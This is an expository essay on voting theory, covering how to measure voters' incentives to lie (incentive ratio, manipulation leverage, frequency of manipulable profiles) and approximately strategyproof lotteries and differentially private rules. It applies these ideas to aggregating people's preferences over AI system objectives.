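The ratio is also meaningful only if utility has a natural zero. If a lie raises a voter's utility from 1 to 2, the ratio is 2. Adding 1 to all of the voter's utilities would not change any choice the voter makes, but the ratio would fall to 3/2. Money and shares of a budget have a natural zero, but preferences over policies usually don't.

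For ranking rules, Lederer supplies a zero by counting the pairs of options that the collective ranking and the voter's own put in the same order. In the earlier example of the Kemeny rule with four options, voter 4 agreed with the honest result on two of the six pairs and with the result of lying on three, so the lie multiplied this voter's utility by 1.5. Lederer's worst cases are much worse:

| Ranking rule | Incentive ratio with m ≥ 4 options | With ten options |
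|---|---|---|
| Any positional scoring rule | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| Kemeny rule | Between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2 | 35 to 45 |
| Minimal Compromise rule | m − 2 | 8 |

A positional scoring rule, such as the Borda count or plurality, gives points for each place on a ballot and ranks the options by their totals. The ratio is unbounded because a voter who disagrees with the result on every pair can still gain by lying. Suppose six voters submit the six possible rankings of A, B and C, one each. Under the Borda count every option gets 6 points, and the tie-break has to produce some ranking, say CBA. The voter with ranking ABC disagrees with it on every pair. If this voter reports BAC instead, B has 7 points, C has 6 and A has 5, so the result is BCA. The result now places B above C, as the voter does, and the voter's utility rises from 0 to 1.

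Under the Kemeny rule, a voter with a utility of 0 cannot gain by lying. The result is the exact reverse of this voter's ranking, so an honest ballot is already as far from the result as any ballot can be. A lie would reduce the result's total distance by at least as much as it reduced any other ranking's. The worst case therefore starts from a voter who agrees with the result on one pair, and that voter's utility can't rise above m(m − 1)/2, the number of pairs.

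Lederer shows that the Kemeny rule comes close to this limit. In the profile used in the proof, two very different rankings tie for the smallest total distance. One voter agrees with the first on only one pair of options and with the second on all but m pairs. If the tie-break selects the first, this voter can make the second win by swapping two neighbouring options on the ballot. With ten options, the swap raises the voter's agreement with the winning ranking from 1 to 35 of the 45 pairs. For variants of the Kemeny rule that penalise large distances more than proportionally, for example by squaring them, the ratio is exactly m(m − 1)/2.

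An infinite incentive ratio may represent only a small gain. Lederer notes that when a designer uses plurality to rank m options, a lie can improve the liar's agreement with the result by at most m − 2 pairs, since it can raise the score of only one option. With ten options, that is 8 of the 45 pairs, whereas the Kemeny rule allows a gain of at least 34. The Kemeny rule is therefore far worse than plurality by additive gain, even though it has the better incentive ratio.

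The Minimal Compromise rule sorts options by the worst place that any voter gives them. Lederer proves that the rule's ratio of m − 2 is the lowest possible in a large class of rules. This class includes every rule that scores each option by how often it appears in each place, sorts by score, and respects any preference that all voters share.

The rule that achieves this low ratio works poorly in large electorates, because once every option is in last place on somebody's ballot, all the options tie and the tie-breaking order determines the whole ranking. With ten options and 100 voters whose rankings are random, this happens about 99.97% of the time. The rule is more attractive when a few voters rank many options, as when five judges rank 100 proposals. Each judge is then sure to agree with the result on roughly a fifth of the pairs, so no lie can multiply a judge's utility by much more than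 five.

Lederer suggests that a bounded ratio may be enough to discourage lying, because finding a profitable lie takes effort. The argument is sound in principle, but a ratio can't be compared directly with that effort. A ratio of 1.1 lets a voter gain 10 cents by lying if the result of voting honestly is worth $1 to them, and $1,000 if it is worth $10,000.

### Manipulation leverage

A designer who collects only rankings may have no good basis for estimating ε or γ. Berker and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining a voter who can either work out the best lie or drive like-minded neighbours to the polls, where the neighbours will vote honestly. The manipulation leverage of a rule is the number of neighbours that always makes driving at least as good as lying.

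More exactly, let P + k be the honest profile P with k extra copies of voter i's true ballot. For an electorate of n voters, the leverage is the smallest number K such that, for every k ≥ K,

voter i likes f(P + k) at least as much as f(P′),

whatever the profile, the voter and the lie. The condition has to hold for all larger numbers of copies too, because under some rules extra honest support can backfire. The definition assumes only that voters can rank the options, so the result holds for any utilities that fit the rankings. A strategyproof rule has a leverage of 0.

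Berker and colleagues illustrate the measure with four options. With 101 voters, their profile is:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (voter 1) | ABCD |
| 1 | DABC |
| 25 | BCDA |
| 25 | CDAB |
| 49 | DCBA |

Under the Borda count, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, D wins with 225 points. C has 224, B has 127 and A has 30. If voter 1 reports CABD, C gains two points and wins. Adding an honest copy of voter 1's ballot gives C one point and D none, so one copy produces a tie, and it takes two to make C win outright, as the lie does.

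Instant runoff also elects D. A is eliminated first, and voter 1's ballot passes to B. C is eliminated next, with 25 votes to B's 26. C's supporters prefer D to B, so D wins easily. If voter 1 reports CABD instead, C has 26 votes after A's elimination and B has 25. B is then eliminated, its supporters move to C, and C beats D by 51 votes to 50.

Honest copies of voter 1's ballot are a poor substitute for the lie. The first few still pass to B when A is eliminated, so they don't help C. With more copies A survives, but if C is eliminated next, its votes pass to D. When ties go against voter 1, D keeps winning until there are 100 extra copies, which give A an absolute majority. The same lie is therefore worth 2 honest votes under one rule and 100 under the other.

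The worst cases for several rules are:

| Voting rule | Leverage | With n = 101, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | m − 2 | 2 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 50 |
| Maximin | About n(m − 2)/(m − 1) | 67 to 69 |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 | 100 |
| Any positional scoring rule with equal points for first and second place | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Maximin elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. For plurality, the worst case is a voter who prefers A, then B, then C, while the other 100 voters split equally between B and C and ties go to C. This voter can elect B by voting for it. To do at least as well by voting honestly, they would need 50 extra votes for A. Under a rule that gives first and second place the same points, extra copies of the voter's honest ballot can never help their favourite overtake their second choice, but ranking the second choice last can.

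The Borda count has low leverage because a dishonest ballot can do only a little more than an honest one. Suppose a voter's lie makes Y win, and the voter prefers Y to the honest winner. The honest ballot already gave Y at least one more point than that winner, and no ballot can give Y more than m − 1 extra points, so the lie made up a deficit of at most m − 2 points. Each added copy of the honest ballot gives Y at least one more point than every option the voter likes less, so m − 2 copies also make up the deficit, apart from details about ties.

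A low leverage conflicts with majority rule. Berker and colleagues prove that with an odd number of voters, the leverage is at least (n − 1)/2 for any rule that treats voters alike and elects the option that beats every other head to head whenever there is one. This bound does not apply to the Borda count, because it sometimes overrules majorities. If 51 voters have the ranking ABC and 50 have BCA, A is the favourite of a majority, but B wins by 151 points to 102. A designer who cannot defend that result has to accept a leverage that grows with the number of voters.

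### Why no rule beats the Borda count on leverage

Berker and colleagues also prove that if a rule treats all voters alike, lets every option win at some profile, and has a leverage of at most K however many voters there are, then K is at least m − 2. The Borda count achieves this minimum. The condition that every option can win matters, because a rule that applied the Borda count to three fixed options and ignored the rest would have a leverage of 1.

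Under a positional scoring rule with m alternatives, the gap in points between first and last place is the sum of the m − 1 gaps between neighbouring places, so the smallest of these is at most 1/(m − 1) of the whole. A voter who ranks X just above Y at the smallest gap can put X first and Y last instead. This has at least as much effect on the contest between X and Y as the voter's honest ballot plus m − 2 copies of it. The Borda count makes all the gaps equal, and any other scale has a gap that is a smaller share of the whole.

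The general proof shows that even rules without points behave in much the same way near a tie. It first extends the rule to fractional numbers of voters, then uses Sperner's lemma, a result about labelled triangulations, to find mixtures of ballots from which a tiny change can make any of the m options win. Near such a mixture, each type of ballot has a weight in the contest between any two options, positive if it supports the first and negative if it supports the second. Because leverage is limited, no ballot can weigh more than K + 1 times as much as any other ballot on the same side.

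The next step uses the m contests 1 against 2, 2 against 3 and so on, ending with m against 1. A tie between m options involves only m − 1 independent conditions, so the weights for these contests are not independent and, with suitable scaling, add up to zero for every type of ballot. The options can be numbered so that the contest with the smallest range of weights is 1 against 2. A ballot ranking the options 2, 3, …, m, 1 supports the first-named option in each of the other m − 1 contests. Between this ballot and its reverse, the weight in each of those contests changes by at least 1/(K + 1) of that contest's range. These changes must be offset by the change in the contest between 1 and 2, which cannot exceed that contest's range. Since that range is the smallest, (m − 1)/(K + 1) is at most 1, so K is at least m − 2. Berker and colleagues found the proof through repeated exchanges with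 the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol, and then rewrote much of it.

The theorem doesn't make the Borda count the best choice for every electorate. With 20 voters and 500 options, its leverage is 498, while plurality's is only 10. Berker and colleagues note that options can greatly outnumber voters in AI evaluation, where a few evaluators or benchmarks may have to compare many models or outputs. It is an open question whether some rule has a leverage that grows much more slowly than n, for example as √n.

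A limit that doesn't depend on n has another advantage when everyone can recruit. Suppose each voter may cast either one false ballot or k + 1 honest ones. Under the Borda count with k = m − 2, honesty is at least as good as lying, whatever the others do. Under rules that follow majorities, lying can be better however large k is. Take three voters with rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. If all are honest, the winner is some voter's last choice. Suppose it is C, voter 1's last choice. If voter 1 instead casts one false ballot for BCA, that ranking has a majority of k + 2 to k + 1, and B wins.

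Leverage compares lying with recruiting, so it is informative only if voters could plausibly recruit. The designer can't use it to reward honesty, because they can't tell which ballots are honest. A lie can still gain a lot when leverage is low. In the Borda example, the lie worth two honest votes changes the outcome from voter 1's last choice to their third, which may be a trivial improvement or an enormous one. In an online survey where one person can register several accounts, low leverage may only mean that cheating by submitting duplicate honest ballots is easier than lying.

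### How often a lie can succeed

The share of manipulable profiles is the number of profiles at which at least one voter can gain by lying, divided by the total number of profiles, (m!)ⁿ. This assumes that all rankings are equally likely and that voters' rankings are independent, which is rarely true. A designer with better information can weight each profile by its probability instead.

A rule's score on this measure may be unrelated to its leverage. Berker and colleagues point out that several earlier studies found the Borda count manipulable more often than other rules. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues note in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) that the share for plurality falls in proportion to 1/√n, because a lie works only when the leading options are almost tied.

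Friedgut and colleagues proved that with three options the share can't be negligible unless the rule is close to one of the exceptions to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Let δ be the smallest fraction of profiles at which the result would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship or a rule with only two possible winners. (The papers write ε for this distance.) When a profile and a replacement ballot are drawn at random, each voter has some probability of gaining by switching to the replacement. Summed over all n voters, these probabilities come to at least Cδ⁶, where C is a positive constant that does not depend on the rule. For a neutral rule, which treats all options alike, the sum is at least C′δ², with a different constant.

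Their proof connects manipulation with Arrow's theorem. If lies rarely work, the choice between A and B can depend only slightly on where voters place C. One can then build a ranking rule that orders each pair of options using only voters' preferences over that pair, and that rarely produces a cycle. Quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem show that such a rule must be close to a dictatorship or nearly always put the same option at the top or the bottom. The original voting rule must therefore be close to a dictatorship or hardly ever elect one of the three options.

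*The Geometry of Manipulation*, by Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, extended the result to neutral rules with four or more options. If a rule's distance from dictatorship is δ, the share of manipulable profiles is at least

10⁻⁴ δ² n⁻³ m⁻³⁰.

For example, plurality with 1,000 voters and four options is neutral if voter 1's ballot breaks ties. This rule differs from every dictatorship at more than 70% of profiles, so δ is at least 0.7. The bound is then about 4 × 10⁻³², far too small to matter to anyone running a vote. The true share is about 6.5% by a normal approximation.

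The theorem shows that, under any neutral rule far from dictatorship, the share of manipulable profiles can't fall exponentially as the electorate grows. Doubling the number of voters divides the lower bound on that share by only eight. If the share halved with each additional voter, it would be about 10⁻³⁰¹ for an electorate of 1,000, which the bound rules out. But neither this theorem nor the one for three options shows that manipulation is common.

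Neutrality is a significant restriction for a designer who excludes some options in advance. A search engine in child-safe mode, for example, can't put an adult page first, even if every voter wants it there. Mossel and Rácz (2018), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the restriction and covered every number of options from three upwards. Their lower bound is

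δ¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶),

where δ is the distance from the nearest rule that nobody can manipulate. With 1,000 voters, four options and δ = 1/2, this is about 10⁻³⁴⁴, which is even smaller than the exponentially small figure of 10⁻³⁰¹. It overtakes the exponential figure at around 1,200 voters. Mossel and Rácz did not try to find the best possible numbers. What matters is that the bound depends on powers of n and m, so exponentially rare manipulation is impossible in large electorates for these rules too.

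### Computational hardness as a barrier

These theorems were partly a response to a 1989 suggestion by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick that a rule could be safe in practice if finding a profitable lie took too much computation. They constructed a rule for which this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving every case would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. In 1991, Bartholdi and Orlin proved the same for the single transferable vote, the general form of instant runoff.

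But NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A problem can be NP-hard even if nearly all the cases that arise are easy, and a voter only needs to solve the case at hand. NP-hardness also offers no protection when there are few options. With three, there are only six possible ballots, so a voter who knows how the others will vote can try them all.

With more options, the quantitative theorems show that a very simple search sometimes finds a successful lie. In the version for neutral rules, the voter lies by reordering four neighbouring options on an honest ballot. With ten options, there are seven places for such a block and 24 ways to order it, so there are at most 168 ballots to try out of more than 3.6 million. Friedgut and colleagues report that if the profile, the voter and the reordering are random, the lie succeeds with probability at least δ²/(10⁹ n⁴ m³⁴). Mossel and Rácz conclude that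 computational hardness cannot hide manipulation completely, even when a rule isn't neutral.

This was a serious setback for the idea, but the case against it isn't complete. Friedgut and colleagues gave three reasons for hope. First, the theorem for four or more options applied only to neutral rules, a gap that Mossel and Rácz have since closed. Second, real votes are far from uniformly random, so real profiles might be harder to manipulate. Third, only a few voters may be able to find a profitable lie easily, while most can't find one or don't have one. The guaranteed chance that a random lie succeeds is also too small to help a manipulator. With 1,000 voters, four options and δ = 0.7, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁴².

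Stronger practical evidence against relying on hardness comes from several studies, cited by Friedgut and colleagues, which found that particular families of rules are fairly easy to manipulate in typical cases, at least for coalitions. Berker and colleagues add that hardness results don't rule out shortcuts that usually work. A designer should therefore treat the difficulty of computing a lie as a modest obstacle that shrinks as software improves. Not knowing how others will vote may be a more lasting obstacle, since extra computing power doesn't remove it.

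### Matching the measure to the design question

The right measure depends on what the designer is worried about and what they can find out about the voters:

| Design question | Measure | What the designer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Would lying be worth its cost? | Additive gain ε, converted into money or another common unit | The largest stakes any voter has, and the cost of a lie |
| Could a voter multiply a small benefit many times over? | Incentive ratio | What counts as zero benefit |
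| Would a voter do better to lie or to find like-minded voters? | Manipulation leverage | The numbers of voters and options, and how hard recruiting is |
| How often will someone be able to gain by lying? | Share of manipulable profiles | A realistic distribution of preferences |

For a scheme that sets a lasting objective, the first question usually matters most, since the stakes may be large and very unequal. The additive gain is also the easiest measure to combine with others. Under plurality with 1,000 voters and four options, ε is 1 in the worst case, but a lie can succeed at only about 6.5% of profiles. A voter who believes all profiles are equally likely therefore can't expect to gain more than about 0.065 by lying. The actual expected gain is lower, because this voter has to be in a position to change the result and choose the right lie without seeing the other ballots. A well-informed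 voter can still gain almost the full 1 when the leading options are nearly tied.

None of these measures includes the harm that lying does to other voters. A designer who cares mainly about welfare has to estimate that harm separately, by working out what the rule would choose once the voters who can gain from lying do lie.

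## Adding chance to the count

A lottery can have a small ε because it can respond to one ballot by shifting only a little probability between options. A designer who accepts a lottery can either insist on exact strategyproofness and accept whatever results it allows, or tolerate a small ε and stay close to a familiar rule.

### Exactly strategyproof lotteries

Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, kept the requirement that voters never gain by lying. Gibbard's 1977 theorem shows that a randomized rule meeting this requirement must be a lottery over rules that depend on only one voter's ballot and rules with only two possible results. Procaccia asked how well such lotteries can imitate a rule that elects the option with the highest score. He measured this by the approximation ratio, which is the expected score of the lottery's winner divided by the highest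 score, taken at the set of ballots where this fraction is lowest.

Procaccia's lottery imitates a positional scoring rule by drawing one voter and then electing an option from that voter's ballot with probability proportional to the points for its place. Under the Borda count with four options, the drawn voter's first choice wins with probability 3/6, the second with 2/6 and the third with 1/6. Lying could only move probability towards options the voter likes less. For plurality, this lottery is random dictatorship.

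Suppose four options have 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 of the first-place votes. Random dictatorship elects the leader half the time, and its winner's expected share is 1/4 + 3/36 = 1/3. That is 2/3 of the leader's share, and no other split among four options gives a lower ratio. With m options the lowest ratio is 2/(1 + √m), which is 0.48 for ten options and 0.18 for a hundred.

No strategyproof lottery does much better when there are many options. Procaccia shows that with 100 voters and 100 options, for any such lottery there is a profile where one option has ten first places, no other has more than one, and the lottery elects the popular option with probability at most 0.2. The winner's expected score is then below 3, although 10 is possible. A rule that uses only one ballot, or compares only two options, is unlikely to find the popular one.

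| Rule to imitate | Best ratio a strategyproof lottery can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Of order 1/√m |
| Borda count | 1/2, plus an amount that vanishes as m grows |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | 1/2, plus an amount that vanishes as m grows |
| Maximin | At most of order 1/m |

Picking an option at random also achieves 1/2 for the Borda count, so the figure of 1/2 is modest. With ten options, Procaccia's lottery raises this to only 0.56. Procaccia concluded that it was difficult to call the results a positive answer to the question in the paper's title.

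Random dictatorship looks better if voters and options are points in a space and a voter's cost is the distance to the winner. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) cites earlier proofs that its expected total cost is at most three times the lowest possible. Let X be the option with the lowest total cost. My distance to your favourite is at most my distance to X, plus yours to X, plus yours to your favourite, which is no more than yours to X. Averaging over all pairs of voters gives the factor of 3. According to *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026), 3 is also the threshold that separates lotteries from deterministic rules. The best earlier lottery that *Stable Voting Rules* cites, from 2024, has a factor of about 2.75.

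This guarantee depends on the spatial assumption. In the earlier example of ten voters with a shared second choice, the compromise was 0.1 worse for each voter than their favourite, while everyone else's favourite was 1 worse. That pattern is impossible with distances, since the other favourites could be at most 0.3 away.

### Mixing two rules

The easiest way to use a small ε is to run a strategyproof lottery most of the time and a better but manipulable rule occasionally. Mennle and Seuken (2015) proved in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* that the mixture's ε is at most the weighted average of the two rules' ε values. The same holds for its deficit, how far it falls short of some other goal in the worst case. So along the best available trade-off, the first small increase in ε reduces the deficit the most.

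Mixing plurality into random dictatorship, however, reduces the deficit very little. If the goal is to elect the option with the most first places, random dictatorship with three options has a deficit of 1/6 of the electorate. Plurality has a deficit of 0 but an ε of 1, so a designer who wants ε = 0.001 can use it only one time in a thousand, which lowers the deficit from 0.1667 to 0.1665. A worthwhile improvement needs a rule that limits each voter's influence at every profile.

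### Probabilities that fall with distance

In *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, Birrell and Pass (2011) built such a rule for any deterministic target. They call it ε-strategyproof, meaning that its additive gain is at most ε.

The construction first assigns each option a distance, which is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for the target rule to elect it. The rule's winner therefore has a distance of 0. Suppose that under plurality B trails A by 8,000 votes and ties go to A. Each voter who switches from A to B narrows the gap by two, so B's distance is 4,001.

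Each option then gets the weight

1 − ξ × distance, or 0 if this is negative, where ξ = ε / (m(m + 1 + ε)).

The lottery elects an option with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

One voter's ballot can change any distance by at most 1, because undoing that voter's change costs one ballot. No weight therefore moves by more than ξ, and the sum of the weights moves by at most mξ. The sum is never below 1, since the target's winner always has weight 1. An option's probability can therefore change by at most

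(ξ + mξ) / (1 − mξ) = ε/m.

Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, changes of this size in m probabilities can't raise anyone's expected utility by more than ε. The true limit is ε/2, because some options must lose whatever probability others gain. A designer could therefore halve the margins in the following example.

Birrell and Pass consider 100 million voters, three options and ε = 0.001. An option's weight reaches zero when 1/ξ = 3 × 4.001/0.001 = 12,003 ballots would have to change for it to win, so the lottery never elects an option that needs more than 12,002 changes. Under plurality, changing one ballot can close the gap by two votes, so the leader is certain to win only with a lead of about 24,000 votes, which is still only 0.024% of the electorate. Birrell and Pass instead round the number of ballots to 12,500 and describe it as a winning margin.

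They also give an exponential version, in which an option's weight is (1 + ε) to the power of −distance/2. With a third option far behind, the runner-up's chances are:

| Leader's margin in votes | Runner-up wins, linear version | Runner-up wins, exponential version |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 48% | 38% |
| 8,000 | 40% | 12% |
| 16,000 | 25% | 1.8% |
| 24,004 | 0 | 0.25% |

The exponential version makes fewer mistakes in close contests but never rules an option out completely. Under the linear version with a margin of 8,000, a supporter of the third option who votes for the runner-up instead raises the runner-up's chance from 40% to 40.003%. This voter gains at most 0.00003, far less than the guarantee allows.

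The construction is much less useful in a small electorate. With 1,000 voters, about as many as in OpenAI's survey, and the same ε, even a unanimous first choice has only a 34% chance of winning, because the other two options are each 501 ballots away. With ε = 0.05, a lead of about 490 votes guarantees a win. The margin needed for a certain win also grows roughly with m², reaching about 110,000 ballots for ten options and ε = 0.001.

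Distance from winning also has to be a meaningful measure of an option's merit under the target rule. Under a dictatorship, every option is one ballot from winning, so being close to winning doesn't show that an option is good. Distances are easy to compute for plurality. For other rules, the general method that Birrell and Pass describe checks every possible set of ballot totals. With three options and 100 million voters, there are about 10³⁸ of these, so a designer would need a faster method suited to the rule.

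### Why order 1/n is the dividing line

Birrell and Pass show that no lottery can elect the target's exact winner with high probability at every profile while keeping the gain from lying within ε, unless the target is a dictatorship. Suppose a lie changes the target's winner from X to Y, and the liar values Y and everything they rank above it at 1 and everything else at 0. If the lottery elects the target's winner with probability at least q at both profiles, honesty gives the liar at most 1 − q and lying gives at least q. The gain from lying is therefore at least 2q − 1. Since this can't exceed ε, q is at most (1 + ε)/2, which is close to one half when ε is small.

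When ε is small enough, an ε-strategyproof rule must be one of Gibbard's exactly strategyproof lotteries. The original theorem states this for ε < 1/(nm³), which is of order 1/n when the number of options, m, is fixed. This agrees with the summary in Birrell and Pass, although Casey and Dickey (2023), in *Quantum Voting and Violation of Gibbard-Satterthwaite's Impossibility Theorem*, later cited the threshold as order 1/n².

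The theorem is too strong as stated. A lottery that follows a fixed dictator with probability 1 − ε and plurality with probability ε is ε-strategyproof for any ε, however small, but voters other than the dictator can manipulate it. The proof does not cover such cases because it is limited to voters whose utilities fall in equal steps down their ranking.

The dividing line also applies to lotteries that imitate plurality well. Suppose a lottery always elects an option within b ballots of winning under plurality, where b is a small share of n. Let A lead B by slightly more than 2b votes, and let a third option, too far behind to be elected, have many supporters who prefer B to A. If these supporters switch to B one at a time, about 4b switches give B an equally large lead over A. B's chance of winning rises from 0 to 1, so at least one switch raises it by 1/(4b) or more. If the voter making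 that switch values B almost as much as their favourite, and A at 0, they gain nearly that much.

A good imitation of plurality therefore needs an ε of at least about 1/(4b), which is of order 1/n or more. The construction shows that a larger multiple of 1/n is enough. The two results are still far apart. For three options and ε = 0.001, the first gives a minimum margin of 250 ballots, while the construction needs 12,002, or about 6,000 with the tighter accounting.

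### Limited influence as a form of privacy

Computer scientists had already studied procedures on which no individual has much influence, for a different reason. Differential privacy is a standard for releasing results computed from personal data without revealing much about any one person. A procedure has privacy level η if changing one person's data never multiplies the probability of any result by more than e^η. (The literature writes ε for η.)

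McSherry and Talwar noticed in 2007 that this also limits the gain from lying. If a lie can multiply the chance of each result by at most e^η, it can multiply expected utility by at most the same factor. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) bounds the additive gain at 2η, for η up to 1 and utilities between 0 and 1. The bound requires no payments and holds whatever the voters want.

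In McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism, voters score each option from 0 to 1, and each option wins with probability proportional to e raised to η/2 times its total score. With a million honest voters, ten options and η = 0.001, there is at least a 99% chance that the winner's average score is within 0.014 of the best. The options can be complete objectives, such as lists of weights. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, so with a million candidate objectives it rises to just 0.037. With only 1,000 voters and the same η, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible gap between average scores, so it guarantees nothing.

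Privacy also weakens only gradually when a designer reuses the reports. Pai and Roth note that combining two results, each with privacy level η, gives a result with level 2η, whatever the designer does with them afterwards. Fifty separate decisions at 0.001 each would together have a level of 0.05. Strategyproof rules have no such general property, since a lie that gains nothing in either of two votes may benefit the voter when the designer combines the results.

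If an option has any chance of winning at one profile, a private rule can never rule it out at another, because changing the ballots one by one can reduce that chance but never eliminate it. *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting* (2022) therefore proves that no private rule can always elect the option that beats every other head to head. Birrell and Pass's exponential version is private in this sense, but their linear version isn't, because its probabilities can fall to zero.

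### Whether indifference is enough

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, objected that McSherry and Talwar's mechanism gives the truth no special advantage, because every report is approximately as good for the voter as any other. A lie can even be slightly better than the truth in every circumstance, and the designer may get a bad result if every voter tells such a lie.

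This problem can be serious when the exponential mechanism is used with scoring. Suppose 510,000 voters value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and 490,000 value B at 1 and the others at 0. With honest scores, B has 949,000 points to A's 510,000, and at η = 0.001 it is practically certain to win. But each voter in the larger group can make A slightly more likely to win by scoring B at 0, however many of the others do so. If they all do, B's total falls to 490,000 and A's chance of winning rises above 99.99%. Average utility drops from 0.949 to 0.51, although no voter ever gains more than about 0.00001 from their own lie.

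Nissim and colleagues proposed a way to give voters a positive reason to be honest. In their example, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes, and each candidate will attend whichever of the two they prefer. The government usually picks the pair by the exponential mechanism, but occasionally it picks a pair at random and assigns each candidate to a programme according to their reported preferences. A candidate who lied may then be assigned to the programme they like less. If the government picks at random often enough, this risk outweighs anything a candidate could gain by lying.

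The remedy works because the government can control a separate result for each candidate. With a shared objective, this is usually impossible because everyone lives with the same outcome. The designer could instead occasionally follow one randomly drawn voter, but, as Nissim and colleagues observe, the expected loss from lying is then only of order 1/n. For this to outweigh a possible gain of 2η, η would have to be at most 1/(2n). With η that small, an option that everyone scores at 1 would be at most 1.28 times as likely to win under the exponential mechanism as one that everyone scores at 0. A designer whose system can be customised can deter lying better by occasionally ignoring the count and giving each user the settings they reported.

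Pai and Roth point out that if buyers must buy a product at any price below the value they state, overstating that value may cost them money, even when they have almost no influence on the price. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) credits Xiao with mechanisms that combine privacy with exact truthfulness. People who care about their privacy may still not report truthfully under these mechanisms, since honesty may benefit them little or not at all while revealing something about them.

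For a shared objective, the main reply, given by Birrell and Pass, is that the effort and discomfort of lying can outweigh a small gain. When the possible gain is 0.00001, even a faint preference for honesty is enough to outweigh it. A scheme can reasonably rely on this if reporting honestly is also the easiest thing to do. The argument is much weaker when an honest answer takes work, such as reading two long responses before comparing them, because a rater with almost no influence has almost nothing to lose by answering at random.

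### Groups that coordinate

Coalitions are a greater threat than individual liars because their members' influence adds up. Under Birrell and Pass's rule, each changed ballot can raise each member's expected utility by at most ε, so a coalition of c members can gain at most cε each, or c²ε in total. With ε = 0.001, a coalition of 100 can gain at most 0.1 per member, or 10 in total. For a coalition of 1,000, the limit is 1 per member, which gives no protection because utility can't rise by more than 1.

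The actual gain may be far smaller. In the contest with a margin of 8,000 votes, suppose 1,000 supporters of the third option all vote for the runner-up. The runner-up's chance of winning rises from 40% to 41.5%, so each of them gains at most 0.015. A designer who wants to guarantee that no member of a group of 1,000 gains more than 0.1 needs ε = 0.0001. The leader would then need a margin of about 240,000 votes, or 0.24% of the electorate, to be certain of winning.

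Private rules have a similar limit, which Pai and Roth put at 2cη for each member when c is much smaller than 1/η. They point out that exact strategyproofness, by contrast, generally offers no protection against coalitions. Under random dictatorship, for example, if the ten voters with different favourites all name their shared second choice, each one's expected utility rises from 0.1 to 0.9. That coalition benefits everyone, so a designer may not want to prevent every joint misreport.

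### Drawing an objective by lottery

How acceptable a lottery is depends largely on how often it could overturn a clear result. Lederer cites experiments in which random dictatorship relied heavily on chance. Birrell and Pass's linear rule leaves the result to chance only when the contest is close. They argue that in their example the uncertain range is so narrow that miscounted and lost ballots could matter as much as the lottery. With 1,000 voters and a small ε, the range covers nearly every contest, so the designer would be asking people to accept a draw that has little to do with their votes.

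Even in a large electorate, two options can be close in votes but very different in their consequences. For example, half the voters might want an AI system to refuse a certain kind of request and half might want it to comply. Plurality would also decide this by a few ballots, but the losers could see that they had fewer votes, whereas in a lottery the larger side may lose. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* notes that voters can feel uneasy about lotteries, particularly those that give some chance to options most people find unacceptable. A designer who uses the exponential version should therefore remove such options before the vote, although this gives considerable power to whoever decides what is unacceptable.

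The draw must also be credible. If the designer can secretly redraw until a preferred objective comes up, the designer is in effect choosing the objective, and the limit on each voter's gain no longer applies. Publishing the probabilities and then drawing in public, by a method that nobody can repeat or predict, would prevent this.

Unlike an elected official, an objective may govern millions of separate decisions. If the designer draws once, all of them depend on that one draw. The designer could instead draw again for each decision, so that the system follows one objective 60% of the time and its rival 40%. If a voter's utility adds up over decisions, the incentive to lie is the same as with a single draw, and the overall result depends much less on chance. But people would find it hard to rely on a system that applied different rules from one decision to the next, and some decisions, such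 as whether to build the system, are made only once.

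## Relying on large electorates and on what voters do not know

Adding chance to the count limits how much any one ballot can change the result. In a large vote, voters' ignorance of each other's ballots has a similar effect without a lottery. The worst-case measures discussed so far compare an honest ballot with a lie while holding everyone else's ballots fixed, as if the voter could see them. A voter who can't see them has to average over all the ballots that others might cast. If a lie changes the result in only one case in a thousand, its expected gain is at most 0.001 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, even if it turns the voter's worst result into the best.

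### The chance of being decisive

Suppose A and B lead a plurality vote, and one voter has the ranking CAB, where C has no chance of winning. An honest vote for C changes nothing. If ties go to B, a false vote for A makes A win when the other voters split evenly between A and B. Let N = n − 1 be the number of other voters, taken to be even, and let each of them vote for A with probability p and for B otherwise, independently of the rest. For large N, the chance of an even split is about

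√(2/(πN)) × (4p(1 − p))^(N/2).

In an even race, p is 1/2 and the second factor is 1. The chance is then inversely proportional to the square root of N, so a hundred times as many voters make it ten times smaller. For any other p, 4p(1 − p) is below 1 and the chance falls exponentially with N.

| Other voters | Even race (p = 0.5) | Lopsided race (p = 0.51) | p equally likely to be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.53 |
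|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.80% | 0.11% | 0.24% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.025% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.080% | 10⁻⁹⁰ | 0.0025% |

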